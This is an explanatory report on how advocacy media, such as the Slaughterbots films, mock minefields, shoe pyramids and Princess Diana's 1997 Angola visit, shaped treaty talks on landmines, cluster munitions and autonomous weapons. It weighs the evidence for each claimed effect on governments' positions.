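# How advocacy media has shaped treaty talks on autonomous weapons

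## What are the talks about, and how could a film affect them?

Advocacy media are films, advertisements, images and staged events made to win support for a policy. Since the early 1990s, campaigners have used them to press governments for treaties against anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives) and autonomous weapons. Willing governments banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing any binding rules. In November 2026 they decided to draft an international instrument by 2028 but left its legal force open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes that outcome to US and Russian opposition. It is hard to establish whether films and stunts had much effect on any of this, partly because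 of the nature of autonomous weapons.

### The weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles and has been in service since 1980. After a sailor switches it on, the gun selects individual missiles itself. According to Sari (2026), during an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without input from an operator.

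*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons generally work. After activation, sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape or weight. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the use of force. The user therefore chooses a description of a target, and the weapon strikes whatever fits it. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition includes ordinary landmines, which are unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It excludes missiles that steer themselves towards a target someone has already picked and software that only helps a commander decide.

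Autonomy is therefore a function, and engineers can build it into many different weapons. Some systems have it only in certain modes. The same drone could fly under remote control in the morning and find and attack targets by itself in the afternoon, and a photograph would not show the difference. This makes autonomous weapons harder to show in a film or poster than landmines, which a campaigner can hold up. The autonomous weapons now in use are also hard to portray as sinister. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally aim them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. The ICRC worries that these limits are eroding as militaries broaden the range of targets and work on swarms.

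Governments have also disagreed about which weapons count as autonomous. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017) noted in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* that the British government counted only systems with advanced cognitive abilities, which would presumably exclude the Phalanx. By December 2025 the negotiators' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. When the final wording came up for adoption in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended.

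### The forum

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980 that exists to ban or restrict weapons which cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, showed 128 member states in March 2025. The convention itself is only a frame. The prohibitions sit in protocols attached to it, which states join separately, and UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes five:

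- Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, which states tightened in 1996, restricts mines and booby traps.
- Protocol III forbids the use of incendiary weapons against civilians.
- Protocol IV, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. UNODA cites it as a ban that came before the weapon's use.
- Protocol V, from 2003, deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions.

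Any member may propose another protocol at any time, so a binding rule on autonomous weapons could become Protocol VI. Members make their main decisions at Review Conferences, normally held every five years. The sixth met in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons between these conferences since 2017.

The CCW works by consensus, meaning that it adopts a decision only when no member objects. Human Rights Watch (2021), a leading member of the campaign against autonomous weapons, points out that this lets a single country block a proposal. The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure only if the other members restricted observers'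 participation, so the members met for three days in "informal mode".

States never clearly decided to work by consensus. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces the practice to the founding conference, where delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The rules of procedure then required later conferences to follow the convention's Article 8, under which members adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention. Disarmament Insight (2011) called this somewhat circular and noted that the same rules provide for votes in several situations. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that a procedure that arose without a decision does not bind future conferences. Rosert takes this to mean that a majority could change the practice, though no Review Conference has done so.

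Consensus also shapes the texts that are adopted. Before the GGE adopted its report in September 2026, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and repeated its view that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. A government can hold that position and still be part of the consensus, which may be why EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?".

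Willing states could instead write a treaty among themselves. Supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition bans did this in the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, where they aimed for consensus but could fall back on a majority vote. Human Rights Watch (2022) wants the same for autonomous weapons, with majority voting on everything, a firm deadline and wide participation. A process could also start in the UN General Assembly, whose disarmament committee can vote, as UNODA (2026) notes. If the talks leave the CCW, however, opponents can stay away, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Rosert adds that governments tend to shift a little over the years if they keep hearing the case for a ban, and that they stop hearing it once the supporters meet on their own.

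Five organisations recur in this report. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six non-governmental organisations launched in 1992, led the push for the 1997 landmine treaty, and the Cluster Munition Coalition did the same for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots, launched in 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is the equivalent coalition on autonomous weapons, and several veterans of the landmine campaign helped to build it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war and takes part in the talks as an expert body. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, released the *Slaughterbots* films and is allied with Stop Killer Robots but does not run it.

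### Four routes from a film to a treaty

A film can affect a treaty only through people, and there are four plausible ways for that to happen.

A film might put an issue on the agenda. Officials have limited time, and they don't hold meetings about a weapon nobody discusses. The first *Slaughterbots* film did not start the talks on autonomous weapons, because FLI released it in November 2017 and the CCW had held its first meeting on the subject in 2014. Where the dates do fit, the best evidence would be a document from the time, such as a minister's briefing note, in which an official gives the film or exhibit as a reason for raising the subject. Comparison with weapons that lacked such media is also useful. The case of blinding lasers suggests that publicity is not always necessary. The ICRC held four expert meetings on them between 1989 and 1991 and lobbied governments with medical and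 legal expertise, mostly without involving the public, and the CCW banned them in 1995.

Media might also put pressure on governments by changing public opinion. Showing this takes separate evidence that a film changed people's minds and that governments responded. A controlled experiment can test the first step. Researchers randomly assign people to watch the film or something else, then ask both groups the same questions. Because chance alone decided who saw the film, a difference in answers too large to be luck can be attributed to it. Such experiments usually don't show whether the effect lasts a month, and they can't show that any government cares. Many people who tell a pollster they oppose a weapon don't think about it when they vote. Evidence for the second step would be a government that changed its position after opinion shifted at home, while similar governments kept theirs where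 opinion had not shifted, or officials who admitted at the time that they were worried about voters.

Campaigners can also try to influence diplomats directly by showing films or presenting survivors at side events next to the official meetings. If this works, some delegation should change its position after the exposure, without an election or a war in between that would explain the change equally well. But delegates speak on instructions from their capitals, so a diplomat who was moved may still read out the same statement the next morning. Testimony from officials can help show whether the exposure had an effect. An archived note from the time is better evidence than an interview twenty years later, when everyone knows how the talks ended. Polite thanks to civil society in an official speech are very weak evidence, since speakers can offer them whether or not they were influenced.

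Finally, media might strengthen the campaign by bringing in recruits, money and partner organisations. Horowitz and Macdonald report that the landmine campaign grew from six organisations to 600 in about four years, and that Stop Killer Robots grew from ten to 64 by late 2017. Effective media could explain this growth, but so could experienced organisers with a popular cause and no films. Records showing a jump in donations or new members just after a release would be more convincing, especially if a comparable campaign that released nothing did not grow. Researchers would still have to show that the larger campaign got something from governments that the smaller one could not.

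The effect of any of these routes depends on the forum. When willing states negotiate a treaty among themselves, media that persuade ten more governments add roughly ten members. In the CCW, media could persuade 127 of the 128 parties without changing the formal result, unless those 127 then shamed the last one into not objecting or left to write their own treaty. So for the Geneva talks, a film's average effect matters much less than its effect on the most reluctant governments. Those governments have reasons for their reluctance that a film does not obviously address. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) attributes the difficulty of regulating autonomy in the CCW partly to the need for new diplomatic language and partly to a military value that states find hard to give up.

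### Why popularity and credit-taking prove little

We can't observe how the landmine campaign of the 1990s would have gone without its photographs. Horowitz and Macdonald explain the landmine ban by leadership, publicity, a good legal argument and access to governments through the UN, and add that few armed forces thought they still needed mines. These factors were all present at once, so we can't tell from the campaign's success alone how much the publicity contributed. Comparing weapons helps, but there are only a few cases and they differ in many ways. Experiments can isolate the cause, but they test ordinary citizens answering a questionnaire. A claim that a film changed a government's position becomes believable when several weak kinds of evidence agree: the government saw the film, it then changed its position, and an insider says the film led to the change.

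View counts are far from enough to show that a film affected the talks. They measure exposure only roughly, because a view can last a few seconds or be the same person's fifth. They don't show whether viewers already agreed with the film or live in countries whose positions were in doubt. They also don't show which way a film moved its viewers, since one that makes autonomous weapons look like science fiction could easily persuade some of them that a treaty isn't urgent.

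Campaigners know better than anyone what they made, when they showed it and who was in the room, and their own accounts are useful mainly for those facts. They mostly have to guess what happened afterwards inside a defence ministry, and they need donors and volunteers who believe that the work is effective. The bias is made worse because coalitions that won a treaty are more likely to write histories than those that failed. When campaigners admit that a stunt failed, the admission deserves more weight because they gain nothing by making it. Politicians' accounts need similar caution. A minister who gave up a weapon because the army no longer wanted it may be happy to say that the public's conscience decided the matter.

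## Did mock minefields, shoe pyramids and Princess Diana help to ban landmines?

Publicity probably helped to ban landmines, mainly by making more governments willing to support a ban in 1995 and 1996. It could not get a ban through the CCW, where a few objectors could block one. Diana, Princess of Wales, is now the best-remembered figure in the campaign, but she joined it after Canada had launched the negotiations that produced the treaty. She may have helped to hold Britain to its commitment and drawn attention to the final talks, though the evidence for even this is thin.

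### The stunts in Vienna and Geneva

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when someone steps on it or disturbs it. Armies traditionally laid these mines to guard positions and steer attackers into their line of fire. In later civil wars, such as those in Cambodia and Afghanistan, fighters also used them to drive people off their land, and the mines kept maiming people long after the fighting stopped. The CCW placed only weak restrictions on them in 1980. When its members met in Vienna in September 1995 for their first Review Conference, campaigners came to ask for a complete ban.

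Peace Magazine's *Vienna Conference Fails* describes how campaigners laid out a mock minefield in the city centre, where a Buddhist monk sat meditating, and showed a film and a photo exhibition. A procession delivered 1.7 million petition signatures from 53 countries. Some 200 Austrian children took six tons of shoes, with hand-drawn butterflies inside, to the president of the Austrian parliament. The shoes represented those that present and future amputees would not need. On 28 September more than twenty speakers from non-governmental organisations addressed the delegates, and survivors described how mines had injured them. Song Kosal, an eleven-year-old from Cambodia, said she wished all children could one day run and play freely.

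Most delegations still regarded mines as legitimate weapons, and military considerations dominated their discussion. They agreed in Vienna to ban blinding lasers but could not agree on rules for mines, so they resumed talks in Geneva in 1996.

Wurst (1996), in *Land Mines*, reports that the campaigners followed the delegates and laid a mock minefield near the entrance to the conference room. They also put up a "Wall of Remembrance" for the 791 people whom mines had killed or injured in a single Cambodian province since the Vienna session. A clock next to it showed a running total of victims worldwide, which had reached 14,650 when the delegates approved the new rules on 3 May. That is about 72 people a day, or 26,000 a year, the campaign's standard estimate, so the clock evidently ran at an assumed rate rather than counting reported accidents.

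The new rules restricted landmines, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Convention End Three-Week Session in Geneva* (1996). Every new mine had to contain at least eight grams of iron, or the equivalent, so that a metal detector could find it. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with 90 per cent reliability, and a backup had to disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. The rules now covered civil wars as well as wars between states. Countries with older stocks could delay some requirements for up to nine years.

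According to Wurst, the countries that made sophisticated mines had wanted to restrict cheap ones, and the countries that relied on cheap mines had wanted to restrict sophisticated ones. The revised protocol left self-destructing "smart" mines legal, which campaigners saw as an endorsement. Mine survivors and deminers wrote to the delegates that they were "outraged". The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, was also disappointed, and said in a statement to the closing session that the protocol did not reflect the "groundswell" of international public opinion for a ban.

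Ireland's delegate, Anne Anderson, explained that her government wanted a stronger text but had accepted this one because it had concluded that nothing stronger could win consensus. Winning over more governments like Ireland's would therefore not have changed the formal result.

Even so, Boutros-Ghali counted 14 countries in favour of a total ban when the Vienna session opened and 34 seven months later. He gave much of the credit to the hundreds of organisations in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. He had called for a ban since 1993, so he was praising allies. But the increase is real, and came before Diana had any part in the campaign.

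Canada is the most important case. In Vienna it did not call for a ban, and the Canadian *Peace Magazine* urged its readers to complain. On 17 January 1996 the Canadian government declared an indefinite moratorium on producing, exporting and using anti-personnel mines. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000) describes how Canadian groups set up a free telephone line, organised letters to officials, recruited the singer Bruce Cockburn and arranged for survivors to testify. The government also put campaigners on its negotiating teams for the CCW talks in 1995 and 1996, which makes it hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of campaigners working beside officials for weeks. Lloyd Axworthy, who became foreign minister later that January, was also unusually receptive.

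### Why more governments supported a ban

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) is the best-known scholarly account of how the campaign worked. Price argues that outsiders taught states to see their security interests differently, whereas political scientists usually assume that states define those interests themselves. The campaigners drew attention to mines by spreading information about them. They tied the proposed ban to rules that governments already accepted, such as the rule against attacking civilians, a technique Price calls "grafting". They also reversed the burden of proof. Armies had never had to justify using mines, but now officials had to explain why they needed a weapon that mostly hurt farmers and children. In Price's view, the campaign persuaded some governments, and others followed because they wanted to belong to the same group of respectable countries.

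Images of victims mattered in this account, and so did data from field hospitals. A photograph of a child who has lost a leg shows what a mine can do, but a sceptical official can answer that all wars produce terrible injuries. The ICRC's surgeons had evidence against that answer. *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices* calls a clinical description by Robin Coupland and Adriaan Korver "an important basis" of the campaign. They studied 754 mine victims at two ICRC hospitals and found three patterns of injury:

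- A person who stepped on a blast mine took the full force of the explosion.
- A person farther away suffered wounds from fragments.
- A person who was handling the mine when it exploded had a third set of injuries.

People who had seen the photographs could now learn that the injury was typical and resulted from how the weapon worked. Rutherford cites another ICRC study, which found that the organization's hospitals used 103.2 units of blood for every 100 people with mine injuries, compared with 44.9 for every 100 wounded people in general. Figures like these made it easier to argue that mines failed an existing test in the laws of war, because the suffering they caused was out of proportion to their military purpose.

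Other numbers in the campaign were much less accurate. Rutherford, a mine survivor who co-founded the Landmine Survivors Network and testified to the US Senate in 1994, says that many of the campaign's statistics were inflated. An early estimate put 35 million mines in Afghanistan, and later ones cut this to 10 million. Even 10 million would have required Soviet forces to lay about 3,000 a day for nine years. The first estimate for the Gulf War was 9 million, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. A Red Cross deminer said the figure for Angola implied four jumbo jets full of mines landing every day for twenty years. Human Rights Watch noted in 1999 that the US State Department had abandoned its estimate that 2.5 million mines were being laid each year, and that deminers were probably now removing more mines than were being laid.

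Journalists and officials repeated the high figures and mostly did not question them until late 1997, when the treaty was nearly finished. Some of the campaign's success may therefore have rested on errors. Rutherford thinks the victims' stories influenced people more than the statistics did, because people who could not picture 100 million mines could understand what had happened to one person. Mike Croll, whose history of landmines Rutherford quotes, opposed the ban but also wrote that images of wounded civilians "rapidly galvanized public opinion" and prompted several countries to restrict mines on their own. As an opponent, Croll had little reason to exaggerate the campaigners' skill, although he may have found it easier to credit their images than their arguments.

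The ICRC normally raises its concerns with governments in private, but in late 1995 it began its first public advertising campaign, against mines. Maslen and Herby (1998), who both worked for the ICRC, say in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that dozens of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies joined in, many of them new to campaigning. The ICRC's neutrality prevented it from attacking particular governments, which it left to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, but gave it access to ministries and officers who would not have met most campaigners. In early 1996 it published a study of how armies had used mines, which concluded that the mines' military value was far smaller than the harm they did. Wurst reports that 44 retired officers from 18 countries endorsed the finding.

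On 3 April 1996 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, one of the campaign's founders, bought a full page in the *New York Times* for an open letter to President Clinton. Fifteen retired commanders signed it, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. They called a ban humane and militarily responsible. The letter apparently did not persuade Clinton. Six weeks later he announced that the United States would keep self-destructing mines until a global ban existed, and would keep older mines in Korea.

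The letter seems to have worked better in South Africa, whose government announced an immediate ban in February 1997. Joe Modise, the defence minister, told Rutherford in an interview that May that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced the decision. Very little other evidence in the landmine case is as good, because Modise was an insider talking about a specific advertisement within months of the decision. But this is one man's explanation, given to a supporter of the ban. South Africa also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations working for a ban, and many of its members knew ministers from the struggle against apartheid. Modise may well have found it more useful to credit a famous general than old friends.

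Meeting survivors in person also changed at least one politician. Senator Patrick Leahy became interested in mines in the early 1990s after he and his wife met several injured children in Central America. He then wrote a US ban on exporting mines, which Congress adopted in 1992 and the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the next year. Other countries copied the ban. But even with that record and the support of the veterans' foundation, Leahy never got the United States to join the treaty.

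Public opinion influenced governments less than campaigners liked to suggest. Rutherford reports a 1996 Gallup International poll in 21 countries, in which support for signing a treaty banning mines ranged from 58 per cent in Japan to 92 per cent in Denmark. Japan signed, but Russia and India did not, although support was 83 per cent in Russia and 82 per cent in India. Governments that expect to fight on their borders can ignore such support. By Rutherford's count, 71 per cent of Middle Eastern states opposed the treaty, compared with fewer than 7 per cent of states in the Americas. Several of Russia's European neighbours have recently left the treaty.

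### From Canada's invitation to the treaty

When the Geneva session closed in May 1996, Canada's delegate announced that his government would host a meeting for governments and organisations that wanted a complete ban. Fifty governments took part in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October, and 24 more sent observers. In his closing speech, Axworthy invited all governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby say the invitation surprised the governments in the room and was far from certain to succeed.

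Within a few weeks Austria circulated a draft. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, with no votes against, urging states to negotiate a binding ban as soon as possible. The resolution wasn't binding, but it made the project look less eccentric. Austria, Germany and Belgium then hosted meetings on the text, where governments disagreed mainly over checking compliance. Some wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties, while others thought that a clear rule mattered more and that heavy inspections would discourage countries from joining.

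The figures below come from the United Nations, Maslen and Herby, and Rutherford. They measure different things, including a vote in New York and treaty signatures.

| Date | Event | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | Review Conference opens in Vienna | 14 favour a total ban |
| May 1996 | CCW adopts restrictions in Geneva | 34 favour a total ban |
| October 1996 | Axworthy calls for a treaty within about a year | About 50 favour a total ban |
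| December 1996 | UN General Assembly urges negotiations | 157 vote in favour, 10 abstain |
| January 1997 | Diana visits Angola | |
| February 1997 | Vienna meeting on Austria's draft | 111 attend |
| June 1997 | Brussels conference | 156 attend, 97 sign a declaration for a ban |
| September 1997 | Oslo conference agrees the treaty | |
| December 1997 | Signing in Ottawa | 122 sign |

The conference that settled the text opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. Only governments that had signed the Brussels declaration could vote, and they could decide matters by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. The United States demanded an exception for Korea, a definition that would let it keep anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and more time before the treaty applied. The others refused, and the United States, which had no veto, declined to join. The delegates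 finished before their three weeks were up, and in December 122 governments signed in Ottawa, or 121 by Maslen and Herby's count.

The campaign's stunts had a more realistic aim in this setting. Paul Vermeulen of Handicap International, an aid organisation that helped to found the campaign, says in Swissinfo's *Landmine ban* that he wondered what he could do in Switzerland to get as many states as possible to sign. His answer was an enormous wooden chair with one leg torn off, which went up opposite the UN's Geneva headquarters in August 1997. He and his colleagues meant the Broken Chair to be temporary, but it still stands there. In the same months, campaigners built pyramids of shoes in many cities and hung one-legged trousers from government buildings.

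By then 97 governments had promised to support a ban, so the chair and the shoes could at most have helped to persuade the last 25 or so, and there is no good evidence that they did. Vermeulen remembers that many of the diplomats in the earlier CCW talks were "very moved" by what campaigners showed them. They may well have been, but they still adopted a text that allowed mines.

### Diana in Angola

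In January 1997 Diana visited Angola, which had been through about twenty years of civil war, as a guest of the British Red Cross. CISR's *Detonating the media* (2020) says around ninety international journalists and television crews went with her. The pictures that people remember show her in body armour at a minefield in Huambo that the British charity HALO Trust was clearing. The BBC made a film of the trip. Diana met people who had lost limbs and called for a worldwide ban on landmines.

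The British government did not share the Red Cross's position. John Major's Conservative government supported an eventual worldwide ban but wanted to keep self-destructing mines in the meantime. The opposition Labour Party wanted a complete ban on making and selling mines in Britain. *Di hits political minefield* (Smithers and Bowcott, 1997) reported that an unnamed minister had called Diana "ill-advised" and said that Britain did not need "a loose cannon like her". Much later, Macau Daily Times' *Princess Diana sparks landmines row* named the minister as Earl Howe, a junior defence minister. The Foreign Office replied that it had briefed her fully before she left and that she was keeping to government policy. According to The Irish Times' *Tory calls princess a loose cannon*, Diana pleaded with MPs to stop arguing about the trip.

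The row probably helped the campaign. Newspapers could otherwise have printed the photographs without mentioning Britain's policy, but to cover the row they had to explain that Britain intended to keep some of its mines. The minister had also picked a quarrel with one of the most popular people in the country. Rutherford says that British policy on mines had never received so much publicity.

The government's released files on the visit include a dispatch from Roger Hart, the British ambassador to Angola. The Jersey Evening Post quotes him as saying that the visit "drew worldwide attention to the evils of mines". He added that the quarrel in London had made little difference locally because the Angolan media had not reported it. The HALO Trust's *the walk that changed the world* also quotes him calling the trip a good start to her campaign. Hart wrote this at the time and had no treaty to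 claim credit for, so his account of the attention is credible. But he was reporting on the visit from Luanda and could not have known whether it had changed anyone's mind in Whitehall. Wired-Gov's *Prime Minister's files from 1997 released* describes the wider release as mostly covering the last months of Major's government, which did not change its policy. Only the next government's papers could settle the question.

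Some organisations that worked with Diana have made much larger claims. The Mines Advisory Group (MAG) is a British mine-clearing charity that helped found the international campaign. On the 25th anniversary of the walk, it reported that its co-founder, Lou McGrath, believed Diana was largely responsible for influencing Canada, Norway, Belgium and others to launch the Ottawa Process.

Princess Diana's trip to Angola came too late to have prompted the first steps towards a ban. Axworthy called for a treaty on 5 October 1996, three months before she went. Austria's first draft and the General Assembly's vote also came before her trip, and Belgium had banned mines in its own law in March 1995. She could have lobbied governments privately in 1996, but this is very unlikely, because she told a seminar co-hosted by MAG in June 1997 that she had been "largely unaware" of the problem until she went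 to Angola (Diana, 1997, *Responding To Landmines*).

The HALO Trust's chief executive says that Diana's visit led the public to see landmines as a humanitarian issue rather than a military weapon. That may be true of many people who had never thought about mines before. But campaigners had been making the same argument since at least January 1991, when a refugee organisation asked the US Senate for a ban after describing the survivors in camps on the Cambodian border. About 50 governments had accepted the argument by the time Diana took it up.

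### What could Diana still have changed?

Diana is most likely to have mattered in Britain. Labour won the general election of 1 May 1997, and about three weeks later Tony Blair's government announced that Britain would ban mines. Rutherford argues that Diana and the charities she worked with encouraged the public to support a ban and Blair to keep his promise. This is a reasonable argument, because governments do drop promises, especially when the army objects. However, Labour had made the ban an election pledge, and its policy was already clear enough in January for critics to accuse Diana of taking Labour's side. Blair's government also acted so soon after the election that it does not seem to have needed much pushing.

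Rutherford's dates also cause problems. Rutherford writes that the change of policy was announced several months after the Angola trip by David Davis, a minister who had said that a ban would sacrifice the armed forces' effectiveness "on the altar of political correctness". But Davis was a Conservative and lost his post at the election. Rutherford also counts Diana's trip to Bosnia as part of the pressure on Blair, but she went in August, nearly three months after the first announcement.

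It is more plausible that Diana helped to persuade Britain to drop an exception from its ban. When the government announced the ban in May, it kept the right to use mines "in exceptional circumstances". It later dropped this exception, which Rutherford attributes to pressure from Diana and British charities. She was still campaigning in June, when Clare Short, the new development secretary, said publicly that the more the princess could do, the better. But the treaty talks could also explain the change. According to Maslen and Herby, one country proposed a similar exception in Brussels and again in Oslo, and the others firmly rejected it. The treaty agreed in Oslo also forbade reservations. Any government that wanted to sign therefore had to give up such an exception, regardless of Diana's campaign. Without a British document that gives the reason, it is impossible to say how much she contributed.

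If Princess Diana did help to shift Britain, she also helped to isolate the United States. Britain had been close to the American position. After it changed sides, the United States and Turkey were the only NATO members outside the treaty. American officials could no longer point to a major ally that agreed with them, but the United States still refused to sign.

Diana's influence on other governments is harder to find. The number that publicly backed a ban rose from about 50 in October 1996 to 97 in June 1997. Her visit fell between those dates, but so did the meetings on Austria's draft, a campaign conference in Mozambique and South Africa's decision. Support had also more than tripled in the year before she became involved. Rutherford quotes research by Richard Price and Daniel Hope, which found that newspapers rarely reported mine accidents before the campaign became prominent and increasingly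 treated them as political news afterwards. Their comparison is good evidence that the campaign as a whole got mines into the news, but it doesn't show how much Diana contributed.

Diana's fame also had drawbacks. When she went to Bosnia in August 1997, survivors told her how mines had blown off their limbs, but much of the press had come to cover her relationship with Dodi Fayed. The *Sunday Mirror* had just published photographs of them together, according to The Irish Times' *Emotional princess highlights suffering of landmine victims in the Bosnian war*. The Independent's *Wrong turning in a minefield* quotes a critic who thought Diana gained far more from the issue than it gained from her. The critic said journalists kept visiting the artificial-limb clinic she had been to in Angola, but the clinic had received no money as a result.

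Diana died in Paris on 31 August 1997, the day before the Oslo conference opened. Norway's prime minister suggested naming the treaty after her. Maslen and Herby, who were in Oslo with the ICRC's delegation, list the media attention after her death among the reasons for the conference's success, along with governments' political will and the skill of its South African chairman, Jakob Selebi. They wrote within about a year and had no special reason to promote her. Still, 97 governments had already agreed on the main elements of a ban, and the voting rule prevented a veto. *Fitting tribute*, an editorial in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post at the time, said that no one had done more than Diana to raise awareness of landmines, but doubted that even she could have brought about a ban.

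The attention may have made it harder for wavering delegations to accept the American exceptions. It also bothered Washington, though the US government kept its position. On 19 September the US defence secretary, William Cohen, complained in the *Washington Post* that coverage of the Oslo talks could make people think the United States was largely responsible for the tragedy.

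## What moved governments to ban cluster munitions?

Governments agreed to ban cluster munitions in May 2008, about eighteen months after Norway took the issue outside the CCW. The campaign had no advocate as famous as Princess Diana, who had campaigned against landmines. Its most useful evidence was a count of unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon, which showed that a model reputed to be the best available failed far more often in war than in trials. The count mostly affected which weapons the treaty covered. Domestic politics probably mattered more in Norway's decision to start the talks and Britain's decision to accept the result.

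### How a cluster munition works

A cluster munition opens in the air to release its submunitions, or bomblets. The bomblet that governments argued about most was the M85, an Israeli model that weighs 292 grams. One type of artillery shell carries 49 of them. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, describe how it works:

1. A timer in the shell fires a small charge 400 to 600 metres above the ground, which pushes the bomblets out of the back. The shell's spin throws them outwards.
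2. A ribbon unfurls from each bomblet, slows its fall and unscrews the striker, the pin that will later hit the detonator.
3. A slide moves across and brings the detonator under the striker. The bomblet is now armed, and a 15-second fuse starts to burn.
4. When the bomblet lands, the striker should set off the detonator. If it doesn't, the fuse should do so a few seconds later.

The fuse is a self-destruct mechanism, which most older bomblets of this kind lack. The explosion drives a jet of copper through about ten centimetres of armour and throws out about 1,200 metal fragments, likely to kill anyone within 10 to 12 metres.

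A bomblet can fail at any of these steps. Another bomblet may dent it as they leave the shell, or the ribbon may tear off or catch in a tree. The self-destruct mechanism often can't destroy a failed bomblet, because it works only if the bomblet has armed itself, and it depends on the same detonator as the striker. The failed bomblet, or dud, then behaves much like a landmine, though it wasn't designed to, because it is still full of explosive and a knock can set it off. In April 2007 a buried M85 killed a woman who disturbed it while working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata.

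All explosive weapons leave some duds, but cluster munitions leave many more because each one contains many small bombs, called submunitions. Østern, in *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, compares ordinary bombs with the CBU-87, an American cluster bomb that holds 202 submunitions. If 5 per cent fail to explode, 500 ordinary bombs leave 25 duds and 500 CBU-87s leave 5,050.

### From Lebanon to Dublin

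Before the war in Lebanon, Norway's government had already promised to seek a ban. In *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie (2009) traces the promise to three parties' coalition agreement of autumn 2005. Borrie worked at the UN's disarmament research institute, watched much of the diplomacy in person and recorded more than 90 interviews, so the book is much better evidence than a campaign's own history. However, Norway funded the book, and Borrie openly admired the campaigners.

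In July and August 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah for 34 days. Both sides used cluster munitions, but Israel used vastly more, especially in the last three days. Human Rights Watch calculates that a typical volley of six rockets released 3,864 submunitions over an area with a radius of one kilometre. The UN's clearance centre in southern Lebanon, relying on Israeli media reports, put the total at around four million submunitions and estimated that about a quarter of them, or a million, had failed to explode. A UN inquiry compared the result to scattering anti-personnel mines across the countryside.

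On 3 November 2006 Norway's foreign and defence ministers announced that their country would lead an effort to ban cluster munitions that caused unacceptable humanitarian harm. The CCW's Review Conference, which opened the following week, agreed only to hold expert discussions the next year, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. They set a goal of agreeing a treaty by the end of 2008. Attendance grew from 49 governments in Oslo to 68 in Lima in May and 138 in Vienna in December.

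The hardest question was which weapons to ban. About fifteen governments, many of them American allies, wanted to keep some of their cluster munitions. Several argued for exempting bomblets that had self-destruct mechanisms or failed less than 1 per cent of the time. Another group, led by countries such as Zambia, Indonesia and Lebanon, wanted no exceptions.

In Dublin, 107 governments negotiated the final text and adopted it on 30 May 2008. It has no exception based on failure rate. A weapon with explosive submunitions is exempt only if it holds fewer than ten of them and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or disable it if it fails. The M85 falls far short of these conditions. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 94 countries signed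 the treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

### Survivors, films and television

Campaigners had brought landmine survivors to the talks of the 1990s, and Handicap International did this more systematically for cluster munitions. After the Lima conference, it began preparing a group of survivors, the Ban Advocates, to speak for the campaign. Some members of the coalition feared that this would exploit the survivors, so Handicap International gave them medical and psychological support and a say in the campaign's decisions. Stan Brabant, who led the work, thought that reluctant governments might more easily dismiss a campaign led mostly by white, Western, able-bodied people.

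The Ban Advocates first appeared as a group in Belgrade in October 2007, at a conference for countries affected by unexploded submunitions. Slađan Vučković, a Serbian deminer injured by an American submunition, told the delegates that he had almost stayed away because he could not face seeing the process fail. Borrie remembers feeling a lump in the throat at such moments and, as an analyst, resenting it. In the CCW, survivors sat at the back with the other campaigners and sometimes spoke at the end of a session, to what Borrie calls "embarrassed silence".

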